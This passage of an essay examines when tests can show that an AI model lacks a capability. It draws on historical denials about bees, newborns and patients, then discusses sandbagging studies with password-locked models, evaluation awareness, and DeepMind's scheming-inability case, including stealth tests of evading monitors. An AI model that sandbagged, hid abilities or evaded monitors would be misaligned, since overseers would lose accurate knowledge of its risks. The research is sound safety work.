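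A measure of internal activity meant to detect deception correctly pointed to Cedar. But it also reacted to a harmless habit of using double negatives, and the testers did not rely on it.

Fine-tuning on a single correct solution was much better at recovering the hidden skills. It raised Cedar's scores above those Cedar reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password, so the training must have taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password did not.

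Fine-tuning also raised the score of Baobab, a model that wasn't sandbagging, by 10 points on difficult science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing sandbagging may be enough for testers to judge how dangerous a model is.

### When a test gives an upper limit

A test result normally shows the least that a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. A developer needs an upper bound to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when elicitation can provide one, and separates what people might get the model to do from what it might do on its own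 once deployed.

Testers can put an upper bound on what people could get out of a model only if they are at least as able as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more capable than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise relates elicitation to the skills, specialist knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker.

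Testers can easily overestimate how well they elicit a system's abilities. For a hacking competition in March 2025, Petrov and Volkov chose 20 challenges hard enough that they expected their own agent to solve about half. Four of the seven competing AI agents each solved 19. One had taken its builder 17 hours to design, and another was just Claude Code with a suitable prompt. In a larger competition a week later, an outside team's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Petrov and Volkov's three agents solved five, three and two. Their software was not designed to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The agents may have used different models, so these differences do not measure elicitation alone, but they show that one team's failure is a poor guide to what other people can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have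 reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

Testers cannot use methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying. Once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy and improve it for years, and no team of testers can match what all of those people might find. METR (2024) therefore advises testers to measure what a model could do with plausible later improvements. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The studies of fixed models give some idea of how large the buffer should be, but their results range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

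Limiting what a model might do by itself is harder, because it may behave differently in a test than in use. Redwood Research's argument is that training removes underperformance if the model also holds back on the training tasks, and if holding back there earns it a lower reward. Each part of this argument can fail:

- **The training tasks may be too different.** Fine-tuning on other kinds of tasks unlocked Cedar, which held back on many tests, but not Oak, which held back on one. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on a random five, a model that holds back on only one of them has an even chance of never being trained on it.
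- **The training may not reward the model's best work.** People cannot reward an answer if they can't tell that it is better than another. Nor can they demonstrate a strategy that they haven't thought of, and a model may do worse by copying a person than by working in its own way.
- **The model may never try what it is good at.** Reinforcement learning can strengthen only successes that occur. One method that Greenblatt and colleagues used made 32,000 attempts in total. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance of even one success to strengthen is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{32{,}000}$, or about 3%.

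A developer could instead argue that its model is not sandbagging. AISI's trends report, which covered models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. This supports the argument for those models, though the auditing exercise suggests that testers could miss a model that sandbagged well.

### Is a planted skill a fair stand-in?

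Researchers usually lock a skill with a little extra training at the end, which a little more training may easily undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that applied simple functions to rows of numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked at the end. The number of examples was still small, which is reassuring, but the task was far simpler than any that real testers worry about.

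The planted skill may also be unusually easy to bring out, because the researchers had just trained the model to perform it well. If a model decided for itself to underperform, its skills could be harder to bring out if it recognised the training as a test and adapted to it. The model could also be easier to detect, because it might have to reason in writing about when and how to fail. Cedar and Oak did not need to do this, because their makers had trained them directly to underperform.

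Some evidence comes from skills that researchers didn't plant and that the model isn't hiding but has never been asked to use. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can produce up to half of the performance gain that fine-tuning would. That few parameters can't store much of a new skill, so most of the ability was presumably there already. *Bits That Count* similarly finds that when a model already has an ability, a tiny amount of information, often from a single example, can bring out much of its best performance.

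Model size matters too. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 written-out solutions from a reasoning model greatly improved the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. This suggests the largest model already had some of the skill, because solutions that taught it from scratch should probably have helped the smaller models more.

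These results suggest that planting a skill is not the only reason it is easy to unlock. They do not show that every unused skill is as easy to unlock, because researchers can count only the skills they have managed to bring out. Locked models have the same limitation, because their makers must be able to demonstrate the skill with the password and so cannot use these models to test for an ability that nobody yet knows how to get from any model.

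## What the cases have in common and how often denials were wrong

Better tests overturned many well-known denials, at least in part, but other denials survived them. In the table, "control" means the part of the new test that ruled out another explanation for its result.

| Entity | Denial | What the earlier test or argument demanded | What changed | Control | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
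| Honeybees | Colour-blind | Moving towards the brightest light | Food on a coloured card | Many shades of grey; no syrup in the test | Wrong |
| Newborn babies | Feel no pain | A reaction that could not be a reflex | Hormone tests during surgery | Random assignment to fentanyl or none | Rejected, though felt pain remains an inference |
| "Vegetative" patients | Unaware | A visible response, often on one occasion | Repeated examinations; imagining tennis in a scanner | Rest periods; correct answers about the patient's life | Wrong for many patients |
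| A man with ALS and no usable movement | Cannot communicate | Imagined movements | Tones that followed his nerve cells' firing | Target tones in unpredictable order | Wrong for him |
| Users of facilitated communication | Do not write the messages | Typing with a helper's support | Helper and speller saw different pictures | Trials in which both saw the same picture | Stands |
| Clever Hans | Cannot do arithmetic | Tapping in front of someone who knew the answer | Questioners who did not know it | Trials with questioners who did | Stands |
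| Elephants | Do not solve problems suddenly | Holding a stick in the trunk | A cube to stand on | No training in moving the cube to stand on it | Wrong for one elephant, though "insight" is disputed |
| Chimpanzees | Do not understand seeing | Begging from a human | Competing for food | Choosing before the rival moved | Probably wrong |
| Nim | Cannot form sentences | Signing with a teacher | Videotapes that also showed the teacher | Comparison with children | Stands for Nim |
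| Language models | Cannot plan | Restacking a few blocks | Newer models | New tasks with random names | Right about GPT-4, wrong in general |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Can barely exploit software flaws | A final answer without tools | Tools and several steps | Same model, automatic checking | Wrong |
| Computers | Will not beat top Go players for decades | Search methods used in chess | Neural networks to guide the search | Public match against Lee Sedol | Wrong |
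| Fish | Feel no pain | A brain like a mammal's | Acid injections and painkillers | Saline injections; handling alone | Open |

Nine of these 13 denials were at least partly wrong, three stand and one is still in dispute.

### Why the experts were wrong

Some tests required a response that the subject could give only with great difficulty or not at all. The chimpanzee Viki could say only about four words, a paralysed patient cannot squeeze a hand, and Meta's hacking test allowed GPT-4 Turbo to give only a final answer. Repeating such a test produces the same failure. Researchers found the mistake by changing how the subject could respond while keeping the problem much the same.

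Other experts had a theory that ruled the capacity out. One way to check such a theory is to apply it to someone who certainly has the capacity. Adults feel pain partly through nerve fibres with little or no myelin, so a lack of myelin could not show that babies feel no pain. A theory that no member of a group has the capacity also fails if one member passes a well-controlled test, as the man with the implant did.

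Some denials suited the practical interests of the people making them. Doctors who feared the effects of anaesthetics on newborns had a reason to doubt that newborns felt pain, and Anand's trials helped by measuring the harm of withholding the drugs. Other people have an interest in finding a capacity, such as parents who want to hear from their child and scientists who want a famous result. These interests aren't evidence for either answer, but they are a good reason to have somebody else run the test.

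A single test can also miss a capacity because the subject did badly that day. Repeated examinations of Chinese patients diagnosed as vegetative found signs of awareness that a single examination had missed. But every extra run is another chance of a false positive, as the EEG recordings made without commands showed. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand how many times to run the test and how many successes to require.

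Finally, experts generalised from a few individuals to a whole kind. For example, they turned failures by GPT-4 into a claim about all language models that write one fragment at a time. Testing other members of the kind exposes this error, and naming the exact model or animal tested helps to prevent it. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they conclude from one elephant, Happy, that elephants recognise themselves in mirrors.

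### Can the record give an error rate?

Four denials outside the table also stood. Dreyfus was right to doubt that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and Turing's proof about programs that stop still holds. In an experiment that ruled out indifference to marks, wild baboons did not recognise themselves in a mirror. In 2026, two strong language models almost never completed a very long calculation without tools. Including these cases, seven denials stood and nine were at least partly wrong.

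That does not mean that experts are wrong 56% of the time when they deny a capacity, because nobody drew these cases at random. A zoologist who says that goldfish cannot read is right, and nobody retells the story. Suppose that a share $w$ of all denials is wrong, and that people are $k$ times as likely to retell a wrong denial as a right one. The share of wrong denials among the stories people retell is then

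$$\frac{kw}{kw + (1-w)}$$

If, hypothetically, 5% of denials were wrong and people were 20 times as likely to retell a wrong denial as a correct one, about 51% of the retold denials would be wrong. Denials could therefore have a low error rate even if many of the famous ones were wrong.

Marginal Revolution's *What Did We Learn From Torturing Babies?* concludes from the history of newborn pain that people should be sceptical of claims that something "cannot feel or think because Y". The case is a good warning against trusting a weak theory over strong signs of distress. But it can't show how sceptical to be of the next denial, which may rest on a much better theory.

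An opposite bias makes denials look more accurate than they were. A wrong denial that nobody retests is counted as correct, which may have happened with locked-in patients whom nobody ever recognised as conscious.

To calculate an error rate, researchers need a group of denials chosen before they knew which were wrong. The best such groups come from studies of patients diagnosed as vegetative. In the Belgian and Chinese studies together, 53 of 133 such patients (40%) showed signs of awareness when researchers examined them with a standardised scale. This figure covers only diagnoses that staff made from ordinary observation, rather than careful testing, in hospitals that took part in research. The scale itself can also be wrong.

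This figure is also easy to misapply. The 40% is the share of vegetative diagnoses that were wrong, but the blog SelfAwarePatterns, summarising the philosopher Jonathan Birch, gives a 40% chance of misdiagnosis for both vegetative and minimally conscious patients.

In the 1993 experiment on facilitated communication, none of the 12 spellers could name a picture that the helper had not seen. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, this result alone is compatible with up to 22% of such spellers being able to pass, but later experiments also found that the helpers controlled the messages. Experts who doubted facilitated messages were therefore right far more often than staff who diagnosed patients as vegetative. Averaging the two groups' error rates would not help anybody judge a denial about an octopus or a new AI model.

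### Confidence and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of selective memory by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to estimate the probability of future events, and gathered tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

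Tetlock also found that experts who explained most things with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many, especially long-range forecasts in their own field. This is a reason to be cautious about denials that rest on a single theory of what reasoning or pain requires.

The 15% figure should not be applied to denials of capacity, because it concerns wars, elections and economies, where the outcome depends on many people's decisions. But feedback probably matters in both cases. Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. They make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses a patient as vegetative may never discover the mistake, particularly if the patient dies after treatment is withdrawn, and so may learn little from experience.

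### Do fish feel pain?

In the early 2000s Lynne Sneddon and colleagues found nerve fibres in rainbow trout that respond to tissue damage. They then injected acetic acid or bee venom into the trout's lips. Robert Elwood, who studies pain in crustaceans, describes the controls in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*. Other trout received saline or were only handled, so neither the needle nor the handling could explain a difference between the groups.

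The trout given acid or venom moved their gill covers faster and took longer to start feeding again, according to *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod*. They also rocked from side to side or rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank wall. A painkiller reduced the rocking and rubbing.

James Rose, Brian Key and other critics accept that fish detect damage but doubt that they feel anything. Rose and colleagues called much of the research "faith-based". Elwood replies that expert reviewers at a British research council had approved funding for the early work. That is a fair answer to the insult, but it doesn't settle whether trout feel pain.

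Key makes a more substantial argument in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*. He objects that researchers infer pain from behaviour without asking whether a fish's nervous system could produce it. He and Rose argue that conscious pain in mammals depends on the cerebral cortex, a layered structure that fish lack.

Mason and Lavery (2022) point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that this argument would also rule out consciousness in birds, which have no layered cortex either. Nobody has shown that six layers are essential. Fish do have a pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the cortex develops in mammals, and it takes part in learning and emotion. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Key himself wrote in 2016 that scientists lacked the tools to prove with a single experiment that fish do not feel pain.

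Mason and Lavery are just as critical of the evidence *for* fish pain. They collected reactions that occur in four kinds of subject that they assume feel nothing:

- plants and single-celled organisms;
- spinal cords cut off from the brain;
- mammals and birds without a cerebrum, the largest part of the brain;
- people who are unconscious or unaware of a stimulus.

Between them, these subjects withdraw from harm, react less after painkillers, change their reactions when deprived of food and learn simple associations. Mason and Lavery conclude that none of these reactions is good evidence of pain in a fish, whether taken singly or together. In Bayesian terms, a sign that is equally likely with and without feeling multiplies the odds of feeling by 1, so even ten such signs leave the odds unchanged.

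This is a strong criticism, but it depends on the choice of subjects. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker thinks that structures in the midbrain, below the cerebrum, may be enough for feeling. If he is right, a mammal without a cerebrum might feel pain, so its reactions would not show that reactions can occur without feeling. The reactions of severed spinal cords and unconscious people would still show this. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) relies heavily on midbrain theories to argue that fish may be sentient, so his disagreement with Key is largely about which parts of the brain produce feeling.

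Mason and Lavery suggest a more demanding experiment with cleaner wrasse, small fish that have passed a version of the mirror test. Researchers would put two marks on a wrasse's head, where it could see them only in a mirror, and make one irritating. Later they would put each mark, now harmless, on the fish's tail, which it can see directly. If the fish reacted only to the mark that used to irritate it, it would be connecting something it had seen in the mirror with an unpleasant state of its own body. Mason and Lavery also want similar tests run on people to find out whether anyone can pass without being aware of the stimulus.

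A large review by Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*, is more favourable to the view that fish feel pain. It describes pain signals that reach the forebrain, fish that come to prefer places where they received pain relief, and fish that weigh harm against hunger. It also warns that very few of the studies have been repeated in other species or settings. Its 17 authors disagree on some questions but all think fish welfare matters.

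Key's defence of his view in the journal *Animal Sentience* drew 43 responses, and Mason and Lavery found that 83% of them took no firm stance on whether fish feel pain. Birch rejects both the flat denial that fish feel pain and the claim that researchers have demonstrated their pain "beyond reasonable doubt", and the evidence supports him on both points. *But It's Just a Fish* notes that British and European law in effect assumes that fish feel pain.

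### Four rules for doubtful cases

People often have to act before such a dispute is settled. Let $p$ be the probability that the entity has the capacity, $D$ the harm of wrongly denying it and $A$ the harm of wrongly attributing it. Acting as if the capacity is there has the lower expected harm when

$$p > \frac{A}{A + D}$$

If untreated pain would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary painkiller, giving the painkiller is better whenever the probability of pain is above 10%. The probability needed to justify acting can differ between decisions about the same person. Teaching a nonspeaking child to read does little harm if the child turns out to be unable to learn. Treating a facilitated message as the child's own accusation of abuse can send an innocent parent to prison, so it requires far stronger evidence.

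Morgan's canon, which favours the simplest mental explanation of an animal's behaviour, is the oldest of four well-known rules for such cases. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894, and later added that a more complex explanation is allowed if there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability it requires. The canon would have kept Clever Hans's audience from wrongly believing that the horse could do arithmetic. But it is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't account for the harm of being wrong. Someone who applied it to newborns could explain crying as a reflex and go on operating without anaesthesia.

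Frans de Waal thought that scientists worried too much about wrongly attributing human traits to animals. A Way with Words' *anthropodenial* quotes the 1997 passage in which he coined that word for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals". His case is strongest for our close relatives. If a chimpanzee and a human behave alike in similar situations, a shared mechanism may be a simpler explanation than two separate ones. The argument is weaker for a fish, and it wouldn't have helped explain how Hans got his answers.

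*Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, a review in The Scientist, objects that de Waal treats the mental continuity between humans and animals as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. Calling a sceptic's view "anthropodenial" has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the animal has the disputed characteristic. For a related reason, Birch thinks calling people who doubt fish pain "sentience deniers" is needlessly divisive.

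In 1984 Anne Donnellan, a researcher in special education, argued that when conclusive data are lacking, teachers should choose the assumption that would do the least damage to a student's chances of an independent adult life if it proved wrong. Jorgensen (2022) applies this "least dangerous assumption" to students labelled intellectually disabled and argues for high expectations. If a school wrongly assumes that a student cannot learn, the student may never be taught, while the opposite mistake usually wastes some lessons.

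Donnellan's rule considers both kinds of error, but it works only if people think of all the harms. Supporters of facilitated communication could argue that the least dangerous assumption is that the messages are genuine, but this overlooks the false accusations and the harm to a person whose own attempts to communicate go unnoticed because everyone is listening to the helper. Assuming that a student can learn is consistent with testing who is typing. The rule also leaves out probability, so a very unlikely capacity could justify expensive measures if a wrong denial would be bad enough.

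Birch's framework deals with probability by setting a minimum standard of evidence. It concerns sentience, which he defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An animal or system is a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. People must then ask whether a precaution is proportionate, which for Birch means permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats other cases. He wants panels of citizens to decide, because he doesn't think a cost-benefit calculation can settle conflicts between values.

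Birch's example of a harmful false negative is Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months at age 26 because of a brain inflammation. Staff assumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube or the suction through her mouth. When she could communicate again, she reported that the suction had hurt and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Birch wants doctors to treat signs of pain in any such patient as pain. He adds that this assumption should have no bearing on the patient's prognosis, which limits the false hope it might give a family.

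The framework can also protect animals before the evidence is strong. In 1992 a British government committee was not certain that octopuses could suffer but recommended protecting one species, *Octopus vulgaris*, in research. In a 2021 experiment, Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had received an injection of acid and preferred one where they had received a local anaesthetic. Octopuses injected with saline showed no change in chamber preference. Birch considers the committee's decision vindicated. By Mason and Lavery's standard, that claim is too strong, because learning to avoid a place may not require feeling. Protecting the octopuses could still be reasonable even if they turn out to feel nothing.

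*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) states that overconfidence about the absence of sentience has repeatedly led people to neglect serious risks. The histories of newborns and unresponsive patients support this, though they do not show how often such denials are wrong. Birch's argument requires a realistic possibility of sentience and a large difference between the harms of wrongly denying it and wrongly attributing it, not an error rate.

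Birch thinks wrongly attributing sentience usually does less harm than wrongly denying it, and that the harm is easier to control. This seems right for pain relief that is cheap and safe, but less clear for more burdensome precautions. Critics of fish protection worry about the food supply. Mason and Lavery answer that meat production in the European Union did not fall after a 2009 treaty recognised animals as sentient. This is weak reassurance, because the recognition may have changed little in practice. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?* warns that attributing sentience too hastily would needlessly restrict people's freedom.

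Writers also disagree about what counts as a realistic possibility. SelfAwarePatterns objects that Birch gives too much weight to midbrain theories that most neuroscientists reject. Lakhany, in a 2026 reply, argues that the framework cannot both stay neutral between theories and guide action. Birch counts the view that all living things are conscious as reasonable, but his standards of evidence exclude plants. If he admitted every reasonable theory's candidates, the framework would cover all life and could not guide action, but admitting only those with certain kinds of evidence means taking a side. Lakhany is right that complete neutrality is impossible, though a rule can still be useful if its supporters state which theories they rely on.

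Of the four rules, Birch's does the most to limit both kinds of harm, because it requires evidence before a precaution is taken and then a check on whether the precaution is excessive. But the rule is about feelings, so it cannot establish whether a patient wrote a message. It was also not designed for dangerous abilities, where a wrong denial mainly harms other people.

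## How AI developers argue today that a model is incapable

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a long document that describes the model's tests and risks. Many system cards contain an argument that the model is unable to cause a particular harm. This is called an inability argument, and it is one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who uses an inability argument doesn't have to show that the model has good aims or that its safeguards work, because a model that can't cause the harm won't do so whatever its aims and whoever is using it.

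### The steps of an inability argument

The full argument has six steps:

1. The developer names a harm, such as a terrorist using the model to develop a new biological weapon.
2. It works out which skills the model would need to cause that harm or help with it.
3. It finds harmless tasks that need the same skills, because nobody can safely test the real thing.
4. It elicits the model's best performance on these stand-in tasks.
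5. It adds a margin for ability that the testers missed and for improvements before the next tests.
6. If the result is still below the dangerous level, it concludes that the model can't cause the harm for now.

Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview's abilities in biology through red-teaming by experts, trials of how much the model helped people, and automated tests.

A mistake at one step can invalidate the whole argument. If the harm doesn't require one of the skills, a model without that skill may still be dangerous. If a stand-in task is hard for an unrelated reason, a model that has the dangerous skill may fail it.

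The margin works only if testers see weaker forms of a skill before the dangerous form appears. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers assume this will happen. Testers get no warning if both forms appear together, or if models improve by more than the margin between rounds of tests.

### What developers claim in 2026

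Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace experts whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

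In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on a problem about rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

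Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, agrees that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, because it is only modestly better than the one before. But he asks what score *would* have crossed it. He also doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance, because one day somebody will find a way round the models' usual failures.

His doubt is reasonable. If a model can do most of an expert's work and lacks only the judgement to pick the good ideas, a single improvement could supply that judgement, and nobody could tell from slowly rising scores when that would happen. The participants also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software alone might raise the scores. AISI saw a sudden improvement of this kind on its hardest hacking range, which one OpenAI model never solved and its successors solved in every completed run. Mowshowitz doesn't propose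 a better test, though, and the existing test's limits are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous.

Claims that models cannot take over AI research rest on less testing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy by the time of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A staff survey is useful because people who work with a model every day see it in many more situations than a test covers, but these staff were judging their own employer's product.

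METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic should have treated the model as reaching the company's threshold for automated AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up such research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A model can nearly double the speed of research without being able to do all of it, so METR's two statements are compatible and the dispute is largely about where the threshold lies.

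Anthropic also cites inability when it argues that its models won't cause a catastrophe by pursuing hidden aims. Claim 1 in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the report's most important claim. Anthropic admits that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes or might change suddenly as models grow.

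Sometimes a developer cannot show that a model is incapable. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability.

### Results without reasons

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that developers published test results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. He gave examples from three companies:

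- OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI still placed it just short of the dangerous level, without stating which result would have changed its mind.
- Google DeepMind supported its judgement about Gemini 2.5 Pro and weapons with scores on six multiple-choice tests, and did not compare them with human scores.
- Anthropic had declared one biology test too easy to rule out danger. For its next models it reported that they were below that test's threshold and did not mention the earlier statement.

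He also found signs of weak elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, the two organizations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

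Stein-Perlman deliberately chose striking examples of weak elicitation, so they don't show how common the problem was. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz was still asking what score would have changed Anthropic's judgement.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It concluded that testers cannot yet show that a model lacks a particular harmful capability, yet it also stated that AI systems were not yet capable enough for humans to lose control of them. If tests can't rule out a harmful capability, this second judgement must rest partly on something else, such as the mistakes that models make in everyday use. The judgement would be more convincing if the paper had explained its basis.

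### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

The argument depends on two skills. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Phuong and colleagues reasoned as follows:

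1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. A model under similar oversight would therefore need stealth at the level of the best humans, as well as basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of stealth and on tests of situational awareness.
3. It therefore lacks at least one skill that it would need, and cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

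The model would need both skills, so the conclusion that it is incapable holds even if one of the two test verdicts is wrong. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But one fault, such as a model that fails on purpose, could spoil both sets of tests. If half of each 20% comes from a shared fault, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 11%.

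DeepMind also set alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays below these thresholds, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will also stay below the dangerous levels. Phuong and colleagues extended their claim only to immediate successors within four months.

### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They tried to refute DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming. Safety engineers often use this approach to counter a developer's bias towards its own product.

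The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires both awareness and stealth. A model needs less awareness if people put the relevant facts into its prompt, and less stealth if it produces more code than anyone can check. The reviewers also pointed to a faulty software update from CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 although nobody was hiding anything. An accident is weak evidence about a model that secretly pursues its own aims, but it shows how much damage one accepted change can do, and someone who made such a change on purpose could call it a mistake.

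If either skill is enough for severe harm, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. In the example with independent errors, there is a 36% chance that at least one verdict is wrong, so the second set of tests no longer makes the argument safer.

The 11 tests of situational awareness also provided less evidence than their number suggested. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and one involved information in log files, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that had the skill but failed each distinct test half the time would fail all three one time in eight, whereas it would fail 11 distinct tests only one time in 2,048.

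Only two of the five stealth tests impressed the reviewers. One required the model to hide evidence of its actions, and the other to get forbidden content past a monitoring program. In a test of steering people towards bad decisions, models succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers counted this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, though the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

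Failing the tests also did not show that a model lacked situational awareness, because it might have had the awareness and not acted on it. A model might realise that a configuration file was blocking its work but leave the file alone because nobody had told it to make changes. It might also recognise the test and fail deliberately. This makes the argument partly circular, since a model with the awareness that the tests look for would be the best placed to hide it. DeepMind did not examine the model's internal activity or use methods designed to elicit hidden abilities, either of which might have helped.

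Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the skills that would matter in real use.

This judgement is persuasive, but some of the reviewers' standards are very demanding. They note that safety engineers often require a failure probability of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to show this, so no set of behavioural tests could meet this standard. The reviewers also judged the argument as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had done so or had meant the argument as research.

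DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version contains no reply. Phuong and colleagues had already raised many of the objections, including sandbagging, poor elicitation and the possibility that a model works too fast for people to oversee. They still thought their conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers object that Phuong and colleagues neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

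### How far the comparison with patients and animals goes

Some of the mistakes in these arguments have also been made in medicine and animal research. Elephants failed a test that required them to hold a stick in the trunk, and a model can fail a test because it lacks a tool. An elephant that doesn't touch a mark on its head may have seen the mark in the mirror and not cared, and Gemini's failure to change a configuration file is similar. In all these cases, the tester has to work out whether the subject lacks the skill, the test is unsuitable, or the subject isn't inclined to do the task.

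AI testers have much better opportunities to find hidden abilities than doctors examining an unresponsive patient. They can run thousands of copies of a model without tiring any of them, train a copy to do its best, and plant a hidden skill to measure how often their methods find it, none of which doctors can do. But the copies all have the same weaknesses, so running thousands of them on one prompt reveals little about how the model would respond to other prompts.

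A model's abilities also change more easily, since someone can give it a new tool or a longer memory overnight. Barrett and colleagues outlined a deployed AI system with 11 components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory and the people who approve actions. By their count, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

Unlike a bee in an experiment on colour vision, a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge that scored readings of the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed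 as a result. The finding means that testers can't assume a model is unaware of being tested. It doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 underperformed on 43% of capability tests, because the audit covered conduct rather than ability.

A developer hopes that a test for danger will find nothing, whereas the relatives of an unresponsive patient usually hope that a test will find awareness. The developer may also be trying to improve situational awareness and planning, because these skills make a model more useful. If that work succeeds, an inability argument that relies on the absence of these skills will fail.

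### Why null results still count

Barnett and Thiergart write that a model's failure in an evaluation "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that it lacks a capability. This is true of many tests, but null results still have some value.

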